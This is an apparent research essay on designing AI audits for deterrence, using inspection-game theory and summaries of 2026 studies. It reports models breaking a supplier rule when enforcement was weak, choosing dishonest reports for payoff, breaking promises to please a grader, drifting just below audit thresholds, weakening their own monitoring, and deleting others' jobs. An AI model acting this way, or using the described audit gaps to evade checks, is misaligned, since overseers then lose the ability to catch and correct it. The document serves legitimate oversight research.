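Many people pay their taxes or buy a train ticket because breaking the rules is too risky. If an AI model responded to risk in the same way, audits could prevent misconduct without ever finding any. Planning audits for deterrence requires a different calculation from Koopman's rule, which maximises the chance that auditors find a target somewhere, because deterrence depends on the chance that they catch a given act.

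### When misconduct does not pay

Suppose that an act of misconduct brings a gain of g if nobody notices and a loss of L if auditors catch it. If they catch it with probability c, the act is worth (1 − c)g − cL on average. It does not pay when

c > g ÷ (g + L).

In 1968 the economist Gary Becker began the study of crime as a weighing of expected gains against expected losses. If an AI would lose nine times as much from being caught as it would gain from getting away with misconduct, auditors need to catch just over 10 per cent of bad acts to deter it. If they recognise misconduct in four out of five of the bad trajectories they read, they have to read just over 12.5 per cent of all trajectories.

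Few developers could manage that across all their traffic. The developer with two million trajectories and 400 random audits catches any given act with probability 0.00016, so deterrence would require a loss more than 6,000 times the gain. In the small deployment from the previous section, where random audits caught 1.7 per cent of evasive acts, a loss 58 times the gain would be enough.

An audit plan that finds fewer bad trajectories can be the better deterrent, because deterrence works only above a threshold audit rate. Suppose two deployments have 1,000 trajectories each, and auditors recognise every bad one they read. Careless errors produce ten bad trajectories in deployment A and two in B, whatever the auditors do. A calculating model would also commit five deliberate acts wherever it expects to gain from them. It loses nine times as much from an act that is caught as it gains from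 one that is missed, so an audit rate above 10 per cent deters it. With 220 audits, the plan that finds the most careless errors puts all of them in A and finds 2.2 on average. The model then commits its five acts in B, which has no audits. Splitting the audits evenly finds only 1.3 errors on average, but it gives each deployment an 11 per cent audit rate, so the model commits none of the five acts.

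Splitting 180 audits evenly gives an audit rate of 9 per cent, which is too low to deter any of the misconduct. The model commits all five acts, and the auditors find about half of one on average. A developer that cannot reach the deterrence threshold in every deployment may do better to reach it where misconduct would do the most harm.

Successful deterrence is also hard to recognise. If auditors find no deliberate misconduct, the model may have behaved well because of the audits, behaved well for other reasons, or misbehaved in ways they cannot detect. Planted cases can help rule out the last explanation but cannot distinguish between the other two.

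### Dresher's inspection game

Hohzaki traces inspection games to a 1962 model by Dresher, who wanted to know how well a limited number of inspections could enforce an arms-reduction treaty. Analysts later used such games to plan the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspections and to study drug smuggling into the United States.

Dresher's game has n periods. An inspector can make m inspections, at most one per period, and an inspectee can violate a treaty at most once. An inspection in the same period as the violation always detects it, in which case the inspector gains 1 and the inspectee loses 1. These payoffs are reversed if the violation goes undetected, and both players get 0 if there is no violation. The inspectee sees each inspection and so knows how many remain.

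Suppose there are two periods and one inspection, which the inspector uses in the first period with probability p. If the inspectee violates immediately, the inspector's average payoff is p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1. If the inspectee waits, there is a probability p that the inspection has already been used, in which case the inspectee can violate safely in the second period. Otherwise, the inspector still has the inspection and the inspectee complies. Waiting therefore gives the inspector an average payoff of −p. The two payoffs are equal at p = 1/3, so the inspector can guarantee −1/3 on average.

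Longer games reduce to shorter ones in the same way. Write I(n, m) for the inspector's average payoff when both sides play optimally. The first period is then this game:

| | Inspectee complies | Inspectee violates |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector inspects | I(n − 1, m − 1) | 1 |
| Inspector does not inspect | I(n − 1, m) | −1 |

Solving it repeatedly leads to a closed formula. If C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i periods out of n, then

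I(n, m) = −C(n − 1, m) ÷ [C(n, 0) + C(n, 1) + … + C(n, m)].

With ten periods and two inspections, the inspector's payoff is −36 ÷ (1 + 10 + 45), or −0.64. Five inspections raise it to −0.20. It stays below zero unless there is an inspection for every period, because the inspectee can wait for the inspections to run out.

The table compares these values with a version in which the inspector chooses the periods at random beforehand and the inspectee cannot see the inspections:

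| Inspections in ten periods | Inspector's payoff, inspections visible | Inspector's payoff, inspections hidden | Chance of inspecting in the first period, if visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.82 | −0.80 | 9% |
| 2 | −0.64 | −0.60 | 18% |
| 3 | −0.48 | −0.40 | 26% |
| 5 | −0.20 | 0 | 40% |
| 8 | −0.01 | 0 | 50% |

With five hidden inspections, each period has a 50 per cent chance of being inspected, so a violation no longer produces a gain on average. A developer with a fixed monthly number of audits should therefore hide from its agents how many remain. It could do this by drawing the whole sample at the end of the month.

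von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, extends the game to an inspectee who may violate several times, with a different reward each time. The inspector's best probabilities turn out not to depend on how many violations the inspectee intends or what they are worth, provided the penalty is always the same multiple of the reward. The inspector can therefore follow the plan without knowing what happened in the periods that nobody inspected. Auditors are in that position with every trajectory they have not read. The stakes do change. With two visible inspections in ten periods, an inspectee who violates once gains 0.64 on average, and one who violates as often as possible gains 2.14.

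A heavier penalty reduces the gain. If the penalty is nine times the reward instead of equal to it, the average gain from a single violation against two visible inspections is only 0.17.

### Announcing the rate but not the targets

In Dresher's game, the inspectee sometimes violates even while inspections remain. If the inspectee always complied, the inspector would have no reason to use an inspection now and would save it, which would make a violation attractive again.

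An inspector who can make a binding promise avoids this problem. In a Stackelberg game, one player commits to a strategy and the other observes it before choosing. Here the inspector announces the probability of an inspection in each period, then inspects at random with that probability. Building on work by Maschler in 1966, von Stengel proves that the inspector should announce the same probabilities as before, but that the inspectee now complies for as long as any inspections remain. At the announced probability, violating is no better than complying, and a very slight increase would make it worse.

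Commitment can greatly reduce the inspector's losses. Suppose the inspector loses 1 if a violation succeeds and 0.5 if an inspection exposes it, because the treaty has still failed. With five visible inspections in ten periods, the inspector's average loss is 0.73 without commitment and 0.20 with it. The inspectee does equally well in both cases.

Announcing which trajectories the auditors will read weakens deterrence. If a developer audits 100 of 1,000 trajectories at random and announces only the rate, each trajectory has a 10 per cent chance of being audited. If the developer also announces the list, the model can misbehave in the other 900 with no risk of an audit.

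An announced audit rate deters misbehaviour only if it is credible. After a year of audits that find no problems, a developer will be tempted to spend the money elsewhere, and a model that predicted this would disregard the announced rate. The developer could make the rate more credible by having an outside organisation draw the sample and confirm that the audits took place.

The announced rate need not be the same everywhere. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* studies people who may overstate their claims to benefits or credit. To make every false claim equally unattractive, an auditor can set the audit rate for each claim at

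(payment − u) ÷ penalty,

where u is the most that a false claim is allowed to gain on average. Suppose claims pay 2, 4 or 8, the penalty is 10 and u is 1. The rates are then 10, 30 and 70 per cent. For an AI developer, the equivalent would be to audit agents more often when they have permissions that would make misconduct more rewarding.

The paper assumes the worst case, in which claimants who are indifferent between honesty and lying do whatever hurts the auditor most. An exactly optimal policy may then not exist, because the auditor has to audit at slightly more than the break-even rate and can always get a little closer to it. Under the paper's assumptions, adjusting the rates after seeing everyone's claims is no better than announcing them beforehand.

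An announced cut-off can be safe too, if the agent gives something up by staying below it. *Optimal Allowance with Limited Auditing Capacity* (Brzustowski and Erlanson, 2024) models a regulator that gives out carbon permits and can audit only a fixed number of firms. In the best scheme, a firm that asks for little gets a basic allowance and is never audited. A firm that asks for more enters a pool from which the regulator picks firms to audit at random. An audited firm gets everything it asked for if its request was honest and nothing if it was false. A firm in the pool that isn't audited gets less than it requested, even if it was honest, which reduces the reward for exaggerating.

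An agent that asks for fewer permissions to avoid an audit loses the ability to do some kinds of harm. A developer could therefore announce that agents with basic permissions will rarely face audits, provided those permissions are harmless.

### Why heavier penalties may not reduce misconduct

Raising the penalty is not always a substitute for expensive audits, because an auditor who also responds to incentives may audit less when the penalty is heavier, leaving the amount of misconduct unchanged.

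*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a game between a solver, which may misbehave, and an auditor, which decides whether to check. The solver keeps its gain from misconduct even if caught, so it breaks even when the audit rate equals the gain divided by the penalty. Suppose an audit costs the auditor 1 unit, catching misconduct is worth 20, and false alarms cost nothing extra. The auditor then breaks even when 5 per cent of outputs are bad. If the solver gains 1 from misconduct and the penalty is 10, the solver breaks even when 10 per cent of outputs are audited. In the only equilibrium, the solver misbehaves on 5 per cent of outputs and the auditor checks 10 per cent.

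Doubling the penalty to 20 lowers the equilibrium audit rate to 5 per cent, but misconduct stays at 5 per cent because the misconduct rate depends only on the auditor's payoffs. Making each catch worth 100 to the auditor would reduce misconduct to 1 per cent. In this model, a company that wanted less misconduct would have to increase what its auditors gain from finding it.

The result depends on the auditor being free to audit less when the penalty rises. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* proves that if the auditor is bound to an audit rate it has committed to, heavier penalties or cheaper audits can only help the auditor.

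Agarwal and colleagues instead changed the rewards during training. They trained two copies of Qwen2.5-Coder, a coding model with seven billion parameters. One copy, the solver, wrote a program or declined to answer, and the other, the auditor, tried to write a test that the program would fail. After each round of training, a controller chose one of eight sets of rewards, favouring those that had produced good results.

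At the start, 61.9 per cent of all the solver's responses were incorrect programs. After 80 rounds with changing rewards, this fell to 28.6 per cent. With two fixed sets of rewards it ended at 59.8 and 60.8 per cent, and training the solver alone left it at 62.2 per cent. On 400 problems from a different benchmark, the solver trained with changing rewards produced incorrect programs 57 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for one of the fixed sets. But it also declined to answer much more often there, and it solved fewer problems overall than the model trained with that fixed set.

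Each method had only one training run, and programming tests give unusually clear evidence of an error. The experiment also doesn't test deterrence in the ordinary sense, because a solver trained this way may write fewer bad programs without expecting an audit. Agarwal and colleagues say that a model has an incentive when training makes a behaviour more likely, and they do not assume that it thinks about rewards.

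### People and companies as the inspected party

The theory applies most directly to people. *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation* (Kim, Choo and colleagues, 2026) proposes overseeing AI with Stackelberg security games, but it treats the people and institutions that build and use models as the strategic actors, rather than the models themselves. In such a game, a defender announces how often guards will protect each of several targets, and an attacker then chooses where to strike. The US Federal Air Marshals Service, the Coast Guard and Los Angeles International Airport have used these games to schedule patrols.

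Kim and colleagues suggest, but do not test, three uses: checking training data for sabotage, dividing reviewers between subjects such as medicine and coding before a model's release, and deciding which models to trust with which tasks. One obstacle is that the defender must estimate how much harm each kind of attack would do.

Deterrence can work well against people, for example when auditors check training data. Companies pay contractors to compare a model's answers, then train the model on their preferences. Kim and colleagues cite research in which corrupting 1 to 5 per cent of such data noticeably changed a model's behaviour. Suppose someone offers a contractor $10,000 to slip 100 corrupted comparisons into a set of 10,000, and the contractor would lose $500 in future work if caught. If a single corrupted comparison were enough, auditors would need a better than 95 per cent chance of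 catching it to deter the contractor. Because all 100 have to get through, randomly auditing about 3 per cent of comparisons is enough to leave the contractor less than a 5 per cent chance of escaping, provided auditors recognise the corrupted ones.

The attacker may not know the exact audit policy, but Kim and colleagues argue for planning as if the attacker does, because contractors can learn which samples or people tend to get a second check. A policy that works against an attacker who knows it will probably also work against one who doesn't.

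Companies that sell access to AI models can cheat too, by running a cheaper model than the customer paid for. Some services require the provider to deposit a stake and take part of it whenever a random check exposes a substitution. Such a scheme passes the usual test if the average penalty for cheating once is at least as large as the saving. Shang, Yu and Chen (2026) show in *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* that this test is too lenient.

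Suppose a provider stakes $1,000, checks catch cheating in one round out of ten, and each catch costs the provider half of its remaining stake. The average penalty in the first round is $50, so a provider that saves $50 a round by cheating only breaks even. But after one catch the stake is $500 and the average penalty falls to $25, while the saving is still $50, so a provider that keeps cheating comes out ahead. Three services that Shang and colleagues examined have penalties large enough to deter cheating in a single round, but the researchers estimate that cheating would still raise a provider's profits by 1.5 to 8 per cent.

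Taking a provider's whole stake the first time it is caught would solve this, but the checks sometimes disagree for innocent reasons, so an honest provider could lose its whole stake. Shang and colleagues instead raise the audit rate and the penalty as suspicion grows, and keep the stake at risk for a time after a provider leaves. In one of their calculations, a provider with no suspicious history needs an audit rate of 0.370 if the rate cannot respond to suspicion, and 0.145 if it can.

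That saving comes from a stress test with deliberately weak basic penalties. With stakes closer to those in use, the penalties alone were strong enough that the suspicion signal did not change the required audit rate. The method also needs a signal that reacts even to occasional cheating. In tests with nine pairs of models, the signal rose fastest when substitution was rare. A substitute that matched the promised model on every signal would remove the benefit.

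### What could an AI model lose?

Contractors and companies have money to lose and can find out how often audits happen. It is not obvious that either condition holds for an AI model. If auditors catch an agent misbehaving, the developer may end the task, restrict the model or retrain it, but these are losses only if the model prefers to avoid them. Deterrence also depends on how often the model believes audits happen, which may be very different from the true rate.

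Training can change a model's behaviour even if the model has no such preference. Penalising a behaviour makes it less likely in later versions of the model. But the model then learns only from the penalties it receives, so it may learn very little if audits are rare.

Becker's theory predicts that a 2 per cent audit rate with a large fine will deter as well as a 20 per cent rate with a fine a tenth as large. Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested this prediction in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*. They trained small models against an imperfect automated grader and audited a random share of the answers. An audited answer received a score from a more reliable grader, minus a fine if the first grader had overrated it too much. The frequent, mild audits produced better answers, which judges preferred about 4 percentage points more often, while rare, severe audits were barely better than none.

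The training method probably explains this. It compares eight answers to the same question and reinforces the better ones. At a 2 per cent audit rate, only 15 per cent of these groups contain an audited answer, compared with 83 per cent at a 20 per cent rate, so the model trained with rare audits usually has no penalty to learn from.

Wang and colleagues also tried auditing only answers whose scores from two graders differed by more than a fixed amount. This worked no better per audit than random selection. Slightly more answers than expected had score differences just below the threshold, much as taxpayers' incomes tend to cluster just below the point where the tax rate changes. Wang and colleagues call this a first sign that models learn to evade a predictable audit.

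### What happens when a model hears about the audits

Telling a model about audits can make it less obedient. Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, gave twelve models the job of choosing a supplier for a company. A regulation required suppliers with an environmental certificate, but the cheapest certified one charged $5,200 and the cheapest of all charged $2,800. Some versions of the instructions added that random audits were unlikely and that the fine was $2,400. Others made the certificate optional but said that an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200. The table shows how often five of the models chose a certified supplier:

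| Model | Required, no fine mentioned | Required, audit unlikely, small fine | Optional, audit likely, large fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 100% | 88% | 79% |
| GLM 4.7 Flash | 83% | 62% | 27% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | 48% | 48% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 34% | 18% |

The small fine only equals the saving from cheating, so cheating would at worst have broken even, even if an audit were certain. Gemini and Gemma always obeyed when given the rule alone, but often cheated once they had the figures. Okamoto and colleagues compare this with a study of day-care centres, where parents collected their children late more often after the centres introduced a fine.

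The large fine should have deterred any agent that only minimised costs, yet Gemini chose a certified supplier only 18 per cent of the time when the rule was optional. The wording of the rule also mattered. GPT-OSS complied in every case, so developers cannot assume that different models will respond to an audit announcement in the same way. The company, not the model, would have paid the fine, so these results concern losses to the model's employer.

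Models respond more strongly to audit incentives when the instructions state the expected payoffs. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to choose between truthful and distorted reports about the factors behind an answer. One rule made the chance of an audit depend on the report, which rewarded omitting factors, while another kept the chance the same for every report, which rewarded honesty. When the instructions listed the expected payoff of each report, models nearly always chose the one with the highest payoff, whether or not it was honest. When they had to work out the payoffs from the audit rule, they chose the truthful report much less often, even when it had the highest payoff.

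In the same study's calculations, a perfectly rational reporter would always tell the truth if the audit rate did not depend on the report, and would do so in 98.4 per cent of cases if every report had at least a 10 per cent chance of being audited. This supports keeping some random audits that a model cannot reduce through its own account.

Exploiting a penalty precisely is also difficult. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (2026) simulated a marketplace whose penalty system forgave a small number of complaints. A model told to lie just enough to stay within that limit lied far too much, and its reputation collapsed. A more capable model might judge the limit better, so a developer should not rely on models making this mistake.

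### Models that learn to please their grader

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) provides the clearest evidence that a model can act like the player in these games. The researchers studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of a training run that included no safety training, to test whether the model did what its developers intended or whatever it thought would be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its work.

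These two motives usually lead to the same behaviour, so the researchers changed what the model believed. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents in which the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty. They trained another copy on documents that reversed the two preferences. They then gave both copies a coding task that could be completed only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

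| Version of the model | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing the task | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version usually broke its promises close to 87 per cent of the time, so the change was due to the belief that the grader wanted honesty. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the tendency to side with the grader also rose on average during training.

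This is partly encouraging for deterrence, because a belief about what the grader rewarded changed the model's behaviour by 78 percentage points with no change to its permissions. But the same motive would give the model no reason to be honest where it expected no grader. Højmark and colleagues point out that a model might also seek approval to avoid retraining or gain influence later, and would stop once it thought its overseers could no longer affect it. In the deterrence condition, c or L would then be zero.

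These were unreleased versions, mostly tested on coding, so the percentages do not describe deployed models. The results still show that training can produce a model whose behaviour depends on whether it expects an audit. The value of deterring such a model also depends on whether auditors can recognise what it did, and the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

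### Misconduct that audits can find but not deter

The main objection to relying on deterrence is that most misconduct seen so far looks like over-persistence, where an agent treats an obstacle, such as a permission it lacks, as a problem to solve. OpenAI suggested this might explain why its agents weakened their own monitoring, though it said it had no satisfying explanation. The Anthropic agent that deleted other people's jobs apparently believed they were its own. An agent that does not realise it is breaking a rule has no reason to weigh the risk of an audit, so raising c or L does not deter it. Audits can still find what it did, and the developer can then correct its training, instructions or permissions.

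The experiment with suppliers gives this view some support. In more than 6,000 violations, the models mentioned the rule in their stated reasoning 96 per cent of the time and then explained that they were breaking it to save their employer money. However, several of them broke the rule more often after learning that enforcement was weak, so they also took the risk of enforcement into account.

Known cases may also mislead auditors about which behavior is common, because an agent that hides misconduct is harder to catch than one that is merely stubborn and acts in plain view. For example, auditors might find half of all over-persistent acts but only one in 20 concealed ones. If they found nine over-persistent acts and one concealed act, they would estimate totals of 18 and 20.

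A developer can test how much its own model responds to the announced audit rate. It could stage tasks that tempt the model to break a rule, and tell the model in a random half of the runs that auditors read 1 per cent of trajectories and in the other half that they read 50 per cent. With 400 runs in each group, a fall in misconduct from 10 to 5 per cent would be unlikely to arise by chance. If the announced rate made no difference, the developer would have little reason to spread its audits for deterrence, and could put them where they were most likely to find misconduct.

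A capable model may recognise that this is a test and behave as it thinks the evaluator wants. Højmark and colleagues avoided stating the grader's preferences in the instructions partly for this reason. A developer could follow their method by training two copies of the model on documents that state different audit rates, although this would take much more work than changing a line in a prompt.
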